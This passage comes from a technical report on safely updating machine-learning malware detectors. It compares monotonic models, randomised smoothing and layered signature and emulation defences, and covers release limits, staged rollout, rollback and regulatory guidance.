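and it detects the modified version as well. The argument sets no limit on how much the attacker adds, and it does not depend on the margin. A file whose score is only just above the threshold is as safe from these changes as one far above it.

The first condition excludes many common features, such as byte proportions, which added content can lower. The number of functions a program imports meets the condition because adding imports can only raise it.

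Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic model on suitably transformed features. So in principle a monotonic detector can be both accurate and robust, but finding the right features is difficult.

To measure the trade-off, the researchers chose 40 features whose values are hard to lower without the source code and compared them with the 2,381 EMBER features. They trained the models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs and tested them on malware from 550 other families. The ranking score (ROC AUC) is the chance that a model scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The last column shows the share of 200 detected malicious files that none of the eight attacks, each limited to one minute, could hide from the model.

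| Features | Decision-tree model | Ranking score | Withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |
| All EMBER features | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| All EMBER features | Monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | Ordinary | 93.8% | 100% |
| EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | Monotonic | 86.7% | 100% |

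With all the EMBER features, the monotonic model was no harder to evade than the ordinary one, because attackers can lower the values of many of those features. With the 40 chosen features, the guarantee held but the ranking score fell by 16 points. Much of the loss is probably because nothing present in a file can make a monotonic model rate it as more benign. The ranking score covers all thresholds, so it does not show how much malware the model would catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

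Removing the features whose values known attacks had lowered gave a better compromise. An ordinary model using the remaining features withstood every attack and scored 93.8 percent, but its robustness is not guaranteed. Although it had no failures among 200 files, its true failure rate against these attacks could still be as high as 1.5 percent, and a different attack might succeed more often.

The researchers also built ERDALT, a neural network that learns from example attacks how to combine features into values that attackers cannot lower. For example, if an attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one, ERDALT can count the two together, so the total stays the same. It scored 93.0 percent and withstood attacks on 96.0 percent of files. Its protection depends on the attacks in its training data, so the researchers call it empirically robust rather than certified.

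They did not test updates, but the proof implies that the guarantee survives retraining if the company keeps the monotonic constraint and uses only features that satisfy the first condition, because the argument applies to any such model. The guarantee does not preserve the old model's detections. If retraining moves an old trojan's score below the threshold, or if the company raises the threshold, the new model misses the trojan. A monotonic model therefore stops attackers who can only add content from exploiting a reduced margin, but it does not prevent lost detections. The company also has to revise the list of permitted changes as attackers' abilities grow, because someone who can rewrite the source code can lower feature values that the proof assumes will never fall.

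Randomised smoothing offers a more limited guarantee. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) divide the EMBER features into groups of about 50. For each file, their method makes 50 copies of the features, sets a random fifth of the groups to zero in each copy, adds noise to some of the rest, and takes a majority vote of the model's verdicts on the copies. If the majority is large enough, the method certifies that no change within a certain radius would alter the verdict.

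The certificate is statistical because it relies on a sample of votes. Even if the model classified all 50 copies as malware, the 95 percent interval for the true share would extend down to 93 percent. The guarantee doesn't cover changes beyond the radius, which Gimenez and colleagues argue is a serious weakness in malware detection, since attackers can change a file extensively as long as it still works. The votes depend on the model, so the company would have to recalculate the certificates after every update.

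### Comparing the options

| Option | Protects against | Main cost | At the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on modified programs | Attacks similar to those in training | Making the programs; some lost detections | Repeat with new malware |
| Robustness-congruent training | Losing resistance that the old model had (images only) | Training with three models | Repeat, with the current model as the old one |
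| EXE-scanner | Modified files from known attack tools | Some new false alarms; weak against some direct attacks | Update both models and check each for lost detections |
| Monotonic model | Any amount of added content, if no feature falls | Large loss of detection with the features tested | Guarantee remains for files the new model detects |
| Randomised smoothing | Feature changes within a radius | 50 model runs per file | Calculate certificates again |

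For a neural network that already receives monthly updates, adversarial training on recent modified programs offers the best balance between supporting evidence and added work. In the AdvDA study, it cut a realistic attack's success rate from 12.9 to 5.1 percent with almost no loss of ordinary detection, and it added about half an hour of work to each update. The company should base the modifications on the attacks it expects, since protection against pixel changes did not help against modified programs.

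EXE-scanner is more useful when the company needs protection quickly or cannot retrain its main model, for example because it licenses the detection engine from another vendor. The gain may not last, so the company should test the add-on on each new month's malware.

A monotonic model would miss too much malware to replace an ordinary detector, but it could run alongside one at a threshold high enough to cause few false alarms. Any malicious file it flagged would remain flagged however much content an attacker added. This would help detect old malware that attackers reuse with small additions, if the company checked after each retraining that the monotonic model still detected the originals. None of these studies tested the two models together, so the company would have to measure how much malware the monotonic model catches at that threshold.

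## Deciding whether and how to release an update

Once the company has tested a candidate model on old malware, modified malware and benign files, it has to decide whether to send the model to customers. It should set its limits for release before testing begins, so that nobody can loosen them to save an update that took weeks to prepare.

### Setting the limits

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that level depends on the application. Each company therefore has to choose its own limits. The table applies invented limits to the earlier example, in which detection of old malware rose from 84.0 to 85.6 percent.

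| Measure | Limit | Candidate's result | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections lost, all old malware | 1% of the files the old model detected | 340 of 8,400 (4.0%) | No |
| Detections lost, any one family | 5%, or one file in families with fewer than 40 files | 60 of 150 in the worst family (40%) | No |
| Attack success on modified old malware that both models detect unmodified | No higher than for the old model | 8%, down from 9% | Yes |
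| Benign files newly flagged | 0.02% | 400 of 1,000,000 (0.04%) | No |

Suppose the old and new models each flag 1,000 of a million benign files. Both have a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, so comparing the rates would not show that the new model flags 400 files the old one accepted. Customers may already have made exceptions for the old false alarms, but a new one can block a program that worked the day before. Widely used programs need a stricter limit on false alarms, since wrongly flagging one operating-system file could disable many computers.

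An update can lower the average attack success rate and still make some files easier to disguise, so the company should also set a limit on these cases, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* calls robustness negative flips.

*SLIFER* (2024), a study of a Windows detector with several layers, shows that an overall detection rate can hide a much lower rate for one type of malware. The detector caught 89 percent of 17,500 malicious files but only 52 percent of keyloggers, which record what a user types. For five of the other six types, it caught at least 97 percent. Adjusting the thresholds raised the overall rate to 92 percent but the keylogger rate to only 57 percent.

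Percentages can also exaggerate a loss when a group is small. On another dataset in the same study, detection of fake security programs seemed to fall from 90 to 80 percent after the adjustment. That dataset had only ten such files, and the later test used about half of them, so one missed file in each test could explain both figures. For small families, a limit on the number of lost detections is more useful than a percentage, and an analyst should examine each loss.

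The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends giving every model an owner responsible for its security. Under its *Machine learning principles*, how often updates need manual testing depends on the organisation's appetite for risk. The owner is a sensible person to set the limits, with advice from analysts who know which malware families are active and support staff who know which false alarms harm customers. Someone other than the developers should approve any exception.

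### What the other layers catch

Signatures, allowlists and behaviour monitoring can make up for some of the model's mistakes. Many signature systems use YARA, a tool that searches files using rules written by analysts. Each rule lists byte patterns or text and the conditions for a match. Unlike a hash, a YARA rule can recognise several variants of the same malware. An allowlist usually contains hashes of known benign programs, and behaviour monitoring looks for harmful actions as a program runs.

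| Model's mistake | Signatures | Allowlist | Behaviour monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unchanged old malware | Catch it if the file or a pattern is listed | No help | May catch it after it starts |
| Misses a modified copy | Catch it only if a listed pattern survives | No help | May catch it if it behaves as before |
| Misses new malware | Usually no help until analysts write a rule | No help | May catch familiar behaviour |
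| Flags a known benign program | No help | Prevents the alarm if that exact version is listed | No help |

These layers can stop only some of the files that get past the model because of a reduced margin, and they don't restore the margin itself. Testers should run the complete product as well as the model alone to see how much the reduced margin affects customers.

### Studies of layered detectors

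The *SLIFER* detector checks each file in layers and stops as soon as one flags it. It first applies about 2,700 YARA rules, then two static models, MalConv and a decision-tree model, and finally a third model that examines the file's behaviour in a Windows emulator.

To test it, the researchers modified 1,000 malicious files by adding content from benign programs, and 388 of them evaded the decision-tree model. The complete detector had caught all 388 before modification and still caught 86 percent afterwards. Without the emulator it caught 76 percent, and without the signatures 71 percent. These figures give some idea of how much protection remains when the main model fails, though the attack was not designed to evade the other layers.

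Signatures helped partly because the added content sometimes triggered a rule. Twenty files matched a rule only after modification. But some rules ignore files above a certain size, so added content could also stop a rule from matching. The company should check its own rules for size limits.

More layers also bring more false alarms. On the larger dataset, the *SLIFER* detector flagged 6.4 percent of benign files, far more than most customers would tolerate. Layering helped against modified files but did not improve ordinary detection when the researchers adjusted the thresholds to give similar false-positive rates. At those thresholds, the decision-tree model alone detected 95 percent of malware and the layered detector 92 percent.

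In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) trained models only on files that neither YARA rules nor an allowlist recognised. The rules caught 24 percent of malware from the training period and 34 percent of malware collected three months later. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, rules combined with a decision-tree model trained on the remaining files did about as well as a model trained on all the files. On the later files, the combination did better.

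This is encouraging but limited evidence about drift. Three months is a short gap, and public collections of rules keep growing, so some rules may be newer than the malware they caught. The researchers also added benign programs from the later period to the training data. The rules alone flagged about 0.9 percent of benign files, so raising the model's threshold could not bring the system's false-positive rate below that.

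The combined systems were also usually harder to evade. In some tests, detection rose when the attacker added more content, because one of the fragments triggered a rule.

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 versions of OBELISK, a detector that combines signatures, a decision-tree model and an emulator. For the signatures, it kept only the 236 rules that caused no false alarms on the training data. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75 percent of attacks when the attacker did not know the rules, but only about 25 percent when the attacker knew them and could avoid them. Products often store signatures on customers' computers, where attackers can study them, so a company should not count on the higher figure.

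The 2026 results also weaken the case for training a model only on files that signatures miss. This saved time, but the versions with both later layers trained on filtered files were the easiest to evade. The training data for such a model may include none of the malware that signatures cover, so if an attacker changes an old file enough to break its signature, the next layer has had little training on that malware.

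The standard version sent every file not yet flagged to the emulator, and the average check took at least four seconds. Other versions sent only the files that the decision-tree model was unsure about. The version that was fastest to train still detected about 96 percent of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, but its emulator layer stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

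In this design, an update can also cause harm without changing the model's verdicts. If the new model is more confident that certain files are benign, the product stops sending them to the emulator. Testers should therefore record how many malicious files reach each layer before and after an update.

OBELISK's results may be optimistic because the researchers did not target the emulator layer or adapt their attacks to the complete detector. They collected the rules in April 2025, three years after the test malware, and did not study drift. Emulation also differs from monitoring a program on a customer's computer, so emulation's weak results do not show that such monitoring is ineffective.

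### Running the old model beside the new one

The company could keep the old model and flag a file if either model flags it. For the invented example, the results would be:

| | Old model | New model | Either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, of 10,000 malicious files | 8,400 | 8,560 | 8,900 |
| False alarms, of 1,000,000 benign files | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The new model detects 500 malicious files that the old one missed, so the pair detects 8,400 + 500 = 8,900. The models share 600 false alarms, so the pair produces 1,000 + 1,000 − 600 = 1,400. Compared with the new model alone, the pair recovers all 340 lost detections but produces 40 percent more false alarms. The company should also test the new model at a lower threshold that gives 1,400 false alarms, since this might detect nearly as much malware without a second model to maintain.

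Together, the old and new models still miss 1,100 of the malicious files, and they give less protection against modified malware than you would expect from the table. The new model already misses the 340 lost files, so an attacker who modifies one of them only has to evade the old model, which attackers have had longer to study.

For the 8,060 files that both models detect, the attacker has to evade both. Suppose a set of changes hides 10 percent of these files from each model. About 81 modified files would evade both models if the models failed independently, and 806 would if they failed on exactly the same files.

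An ordinary update will probably produce something closer to the second outcome, because the two models usually share features and most of their training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which attacks carried over from one model to another because the models had learned similar boundaries between classes. A company can measure the overlap by running the same modified files through both models and checking which modifications evade both.

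Running the old model alongside the updated one is most useful as a temporary measure while developers repair the lost detections. The old model will detect less new malware as it ages, but its false alarms will continue.

### Staged release and rollback

NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one, because its results may differ from the old model's, especially on cases the old model found difficult. It suggests running the updated model in parallel for comparison, or giving it to a small group of users first. For a malware detector, a staged release could work as follows:

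1. Run the new model on incoming files without acting on its verdicts. Analysts examine files on which it disagrees with the current model.
2. Let the new model protect a small, varied group of customers while the old model continues to score their files in the background.
3. Expand the group in steps if lost detections, false alarms and the number of files reaching each layer stay within their limits.
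4. Keep comparing the models after full release until late labels have arrived.

Releasing an update to a small group of computers first can reveal common problems but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose the new model wrongly flags a specialist program installed on one in 10,000 computers. A random group of 1,000 computers has only about a 10 percent chance of including one with that program, while a group of 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance.

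Customers seldom notice missed malware, so it helps to keep the old model running in the background and have analysts examine the files that only the old model would have blocked. A staged release gives any attacker in the first group an early chance to test the new model, so it should not last longer than the company needs.

Some products train a separate model on each customer's computer. The NCSC warns that each copy may then behave differently from the others. A central release test cannot cover all those versions, so the product needs local checks and a way to return to a tested model.

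Rollback means replacing a released model with an earlier version. The company needs to store the earlier model with its threshold, feature-extraction software and matching rules, because an old model may give wrong results if it receives features in a new format. It should also decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback and who can order one.

Returning to the old model can make detection worse. In the invented example, it would recover 340 detections but lose 500 others. If the losses are few and known, the company can add signatures for the missed malware and use both models until it has a repaired version.

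Poisoned training data is a stronger reason to roll back. The company also has to remove the poisoned files, or it may train the next model on them again. If the files arrived several updates ago, the previous model may be affected too, so the company should keep several older models and a record of the data used to train each one.

### Keeping old samples and retraining on everything

NCSC recommends that organisations record how long they will keep each dataset and consider whether they may need the data later to explain a decision. Neither NCSC nor the joint US and allied guidance discussed below sets a fixed retention period for old files. Age alone is a poor reason to delete malware, because attackers reuse old files and dormant techniques can return.

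A reasonable policy is to keep some malware from every family for as long as customers use systems it could infect. Stored features are enough for replay, but the company needs the original files to test modified copies. It may have to delete customers' benign files sooner for privacy reasons, but it can replace some with public software.

How long periodic cumulative retraining takes depends on the model. OBELISK's full training took more than 100 hours, mostly because of data preparation. Extracting static features took about 0.26 seconds per file, and emulation took 8.1 seconds. At those rates, processing a million files one at a time would take about three days for static features and 94 days for emulation. A company that stores the results has to process each file only once, unless it changes its features or emulator.

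Training decision trees on stored features may take only minutes, so a company could retrain them on all its data at every update. If a model takes more computation to train, the company could train a cumulative version, using all the data, every few months and compare it with the current one. Frequent cumulative retraining is worthwhile if the cumulative version detects much more old malware and is no worse on recent files. In the earlier Android tests by Ghiani and colleagues, cumulative models detected 3 to 7 percentage points more past malware than fine-tuned models did.

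Cumulative retraining outside the normal schedule is justified if small losses have added up over several updates, or if the company has found poisoned data or changed the model's features. If it found poisoned data, it must clean the archive before retraining. The new model still has to meet the release limits, because cumulative retraining also causes some lost detections.

### Updating or waiting

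A company that rejects an update leaves its customers with an aging model. *Machine Learning (In) Security* cites an estimate that 30 percent of the Windows malware released each day may belong to unknown families. The figure in *PhantomCall* is only 3 to 5 percent, so the share evidently depends on the data and how researchers define a family. A company should therefore measure how quickly its own model's performance declines.

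The *EMBER2024* results suggest that waiting a few weeks to release an update is often safe. If the update fails its tests, the company usually has time to repair it, and analysts can write signatures for urgent new threats in the meantime.

The decision should take into account how often attackers use each kind of malware. Suppose customers face 1,000 attacks a month with new malware and 300 with old malware, and the new model detects 4 percentage points more of the new malware but 4 points less of the old. Releasing it would stop 40 more attacks with new malware each month and let through 12 more with old malware. But if half the old-malware attacks used one family that the new model no longer recognised, releasing it would let through at least 150 old-malware attacks a month.

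In the first case, the company should probably release the update with signatures for the lost files, even if this requires an exception to its limits. In the second, it should restore detection of the active family first. Unless an emergency leaves no time, it should also delay an update that makes modified malware much harder to catch, because signatures for known files will not solve that problem.

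### What official guidance requires

Official guidance supports testing every update but provides few rules specific to malware detectors. The NIST guide is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues recommend assessing properties such as accuracy and robustness together, because improving one can weaken another. They use malware classification as an example of clean-label poisoning. They also note that testing a model against attacks before release can make successful attacks harder but cannot rule them out.

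In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, guidance on training data. It calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. It also recommends tracking where data came from, signing every revision and keeping a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. These records would help a company find poisoned files and decide which model to restore.

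Other parts of the guidance fit malware detection less well. The agencies advise using authoritative sources where possible, checking that datasets contain no malicious material and not storing suspicious data. A company that builds malware detectors needs malicious files from untrusted sources, so it has to isolate and label them instead of rejecting them all. The guidance is also advisory. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) encourages federal agencies, defence companies and infrastructure operators to review it.

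The NCSC's principles are also guidance, not law. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, security needs to be reassessed for every new model version, possibly several times a day. A company that updates that often would have to automate most of its tests and send only unusual results to analysts.

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to high-risk systems. It requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Developers can make them more robust with measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. If the systems continue to learn after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. A malware detector that trains on its own mistaken labels has a similar problem.

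Under Recital 155 of the EU AI Act (AI Act Explorer), monitoring after release should help providers deal with risks from systems that keep learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on these two topics.

Malware detection is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include safety components of critical infrastructure, but Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An ordinary malware detector therefore seems to fall outside Article 15, though a company should seek legal advice if its detector is part of a high-risk system.
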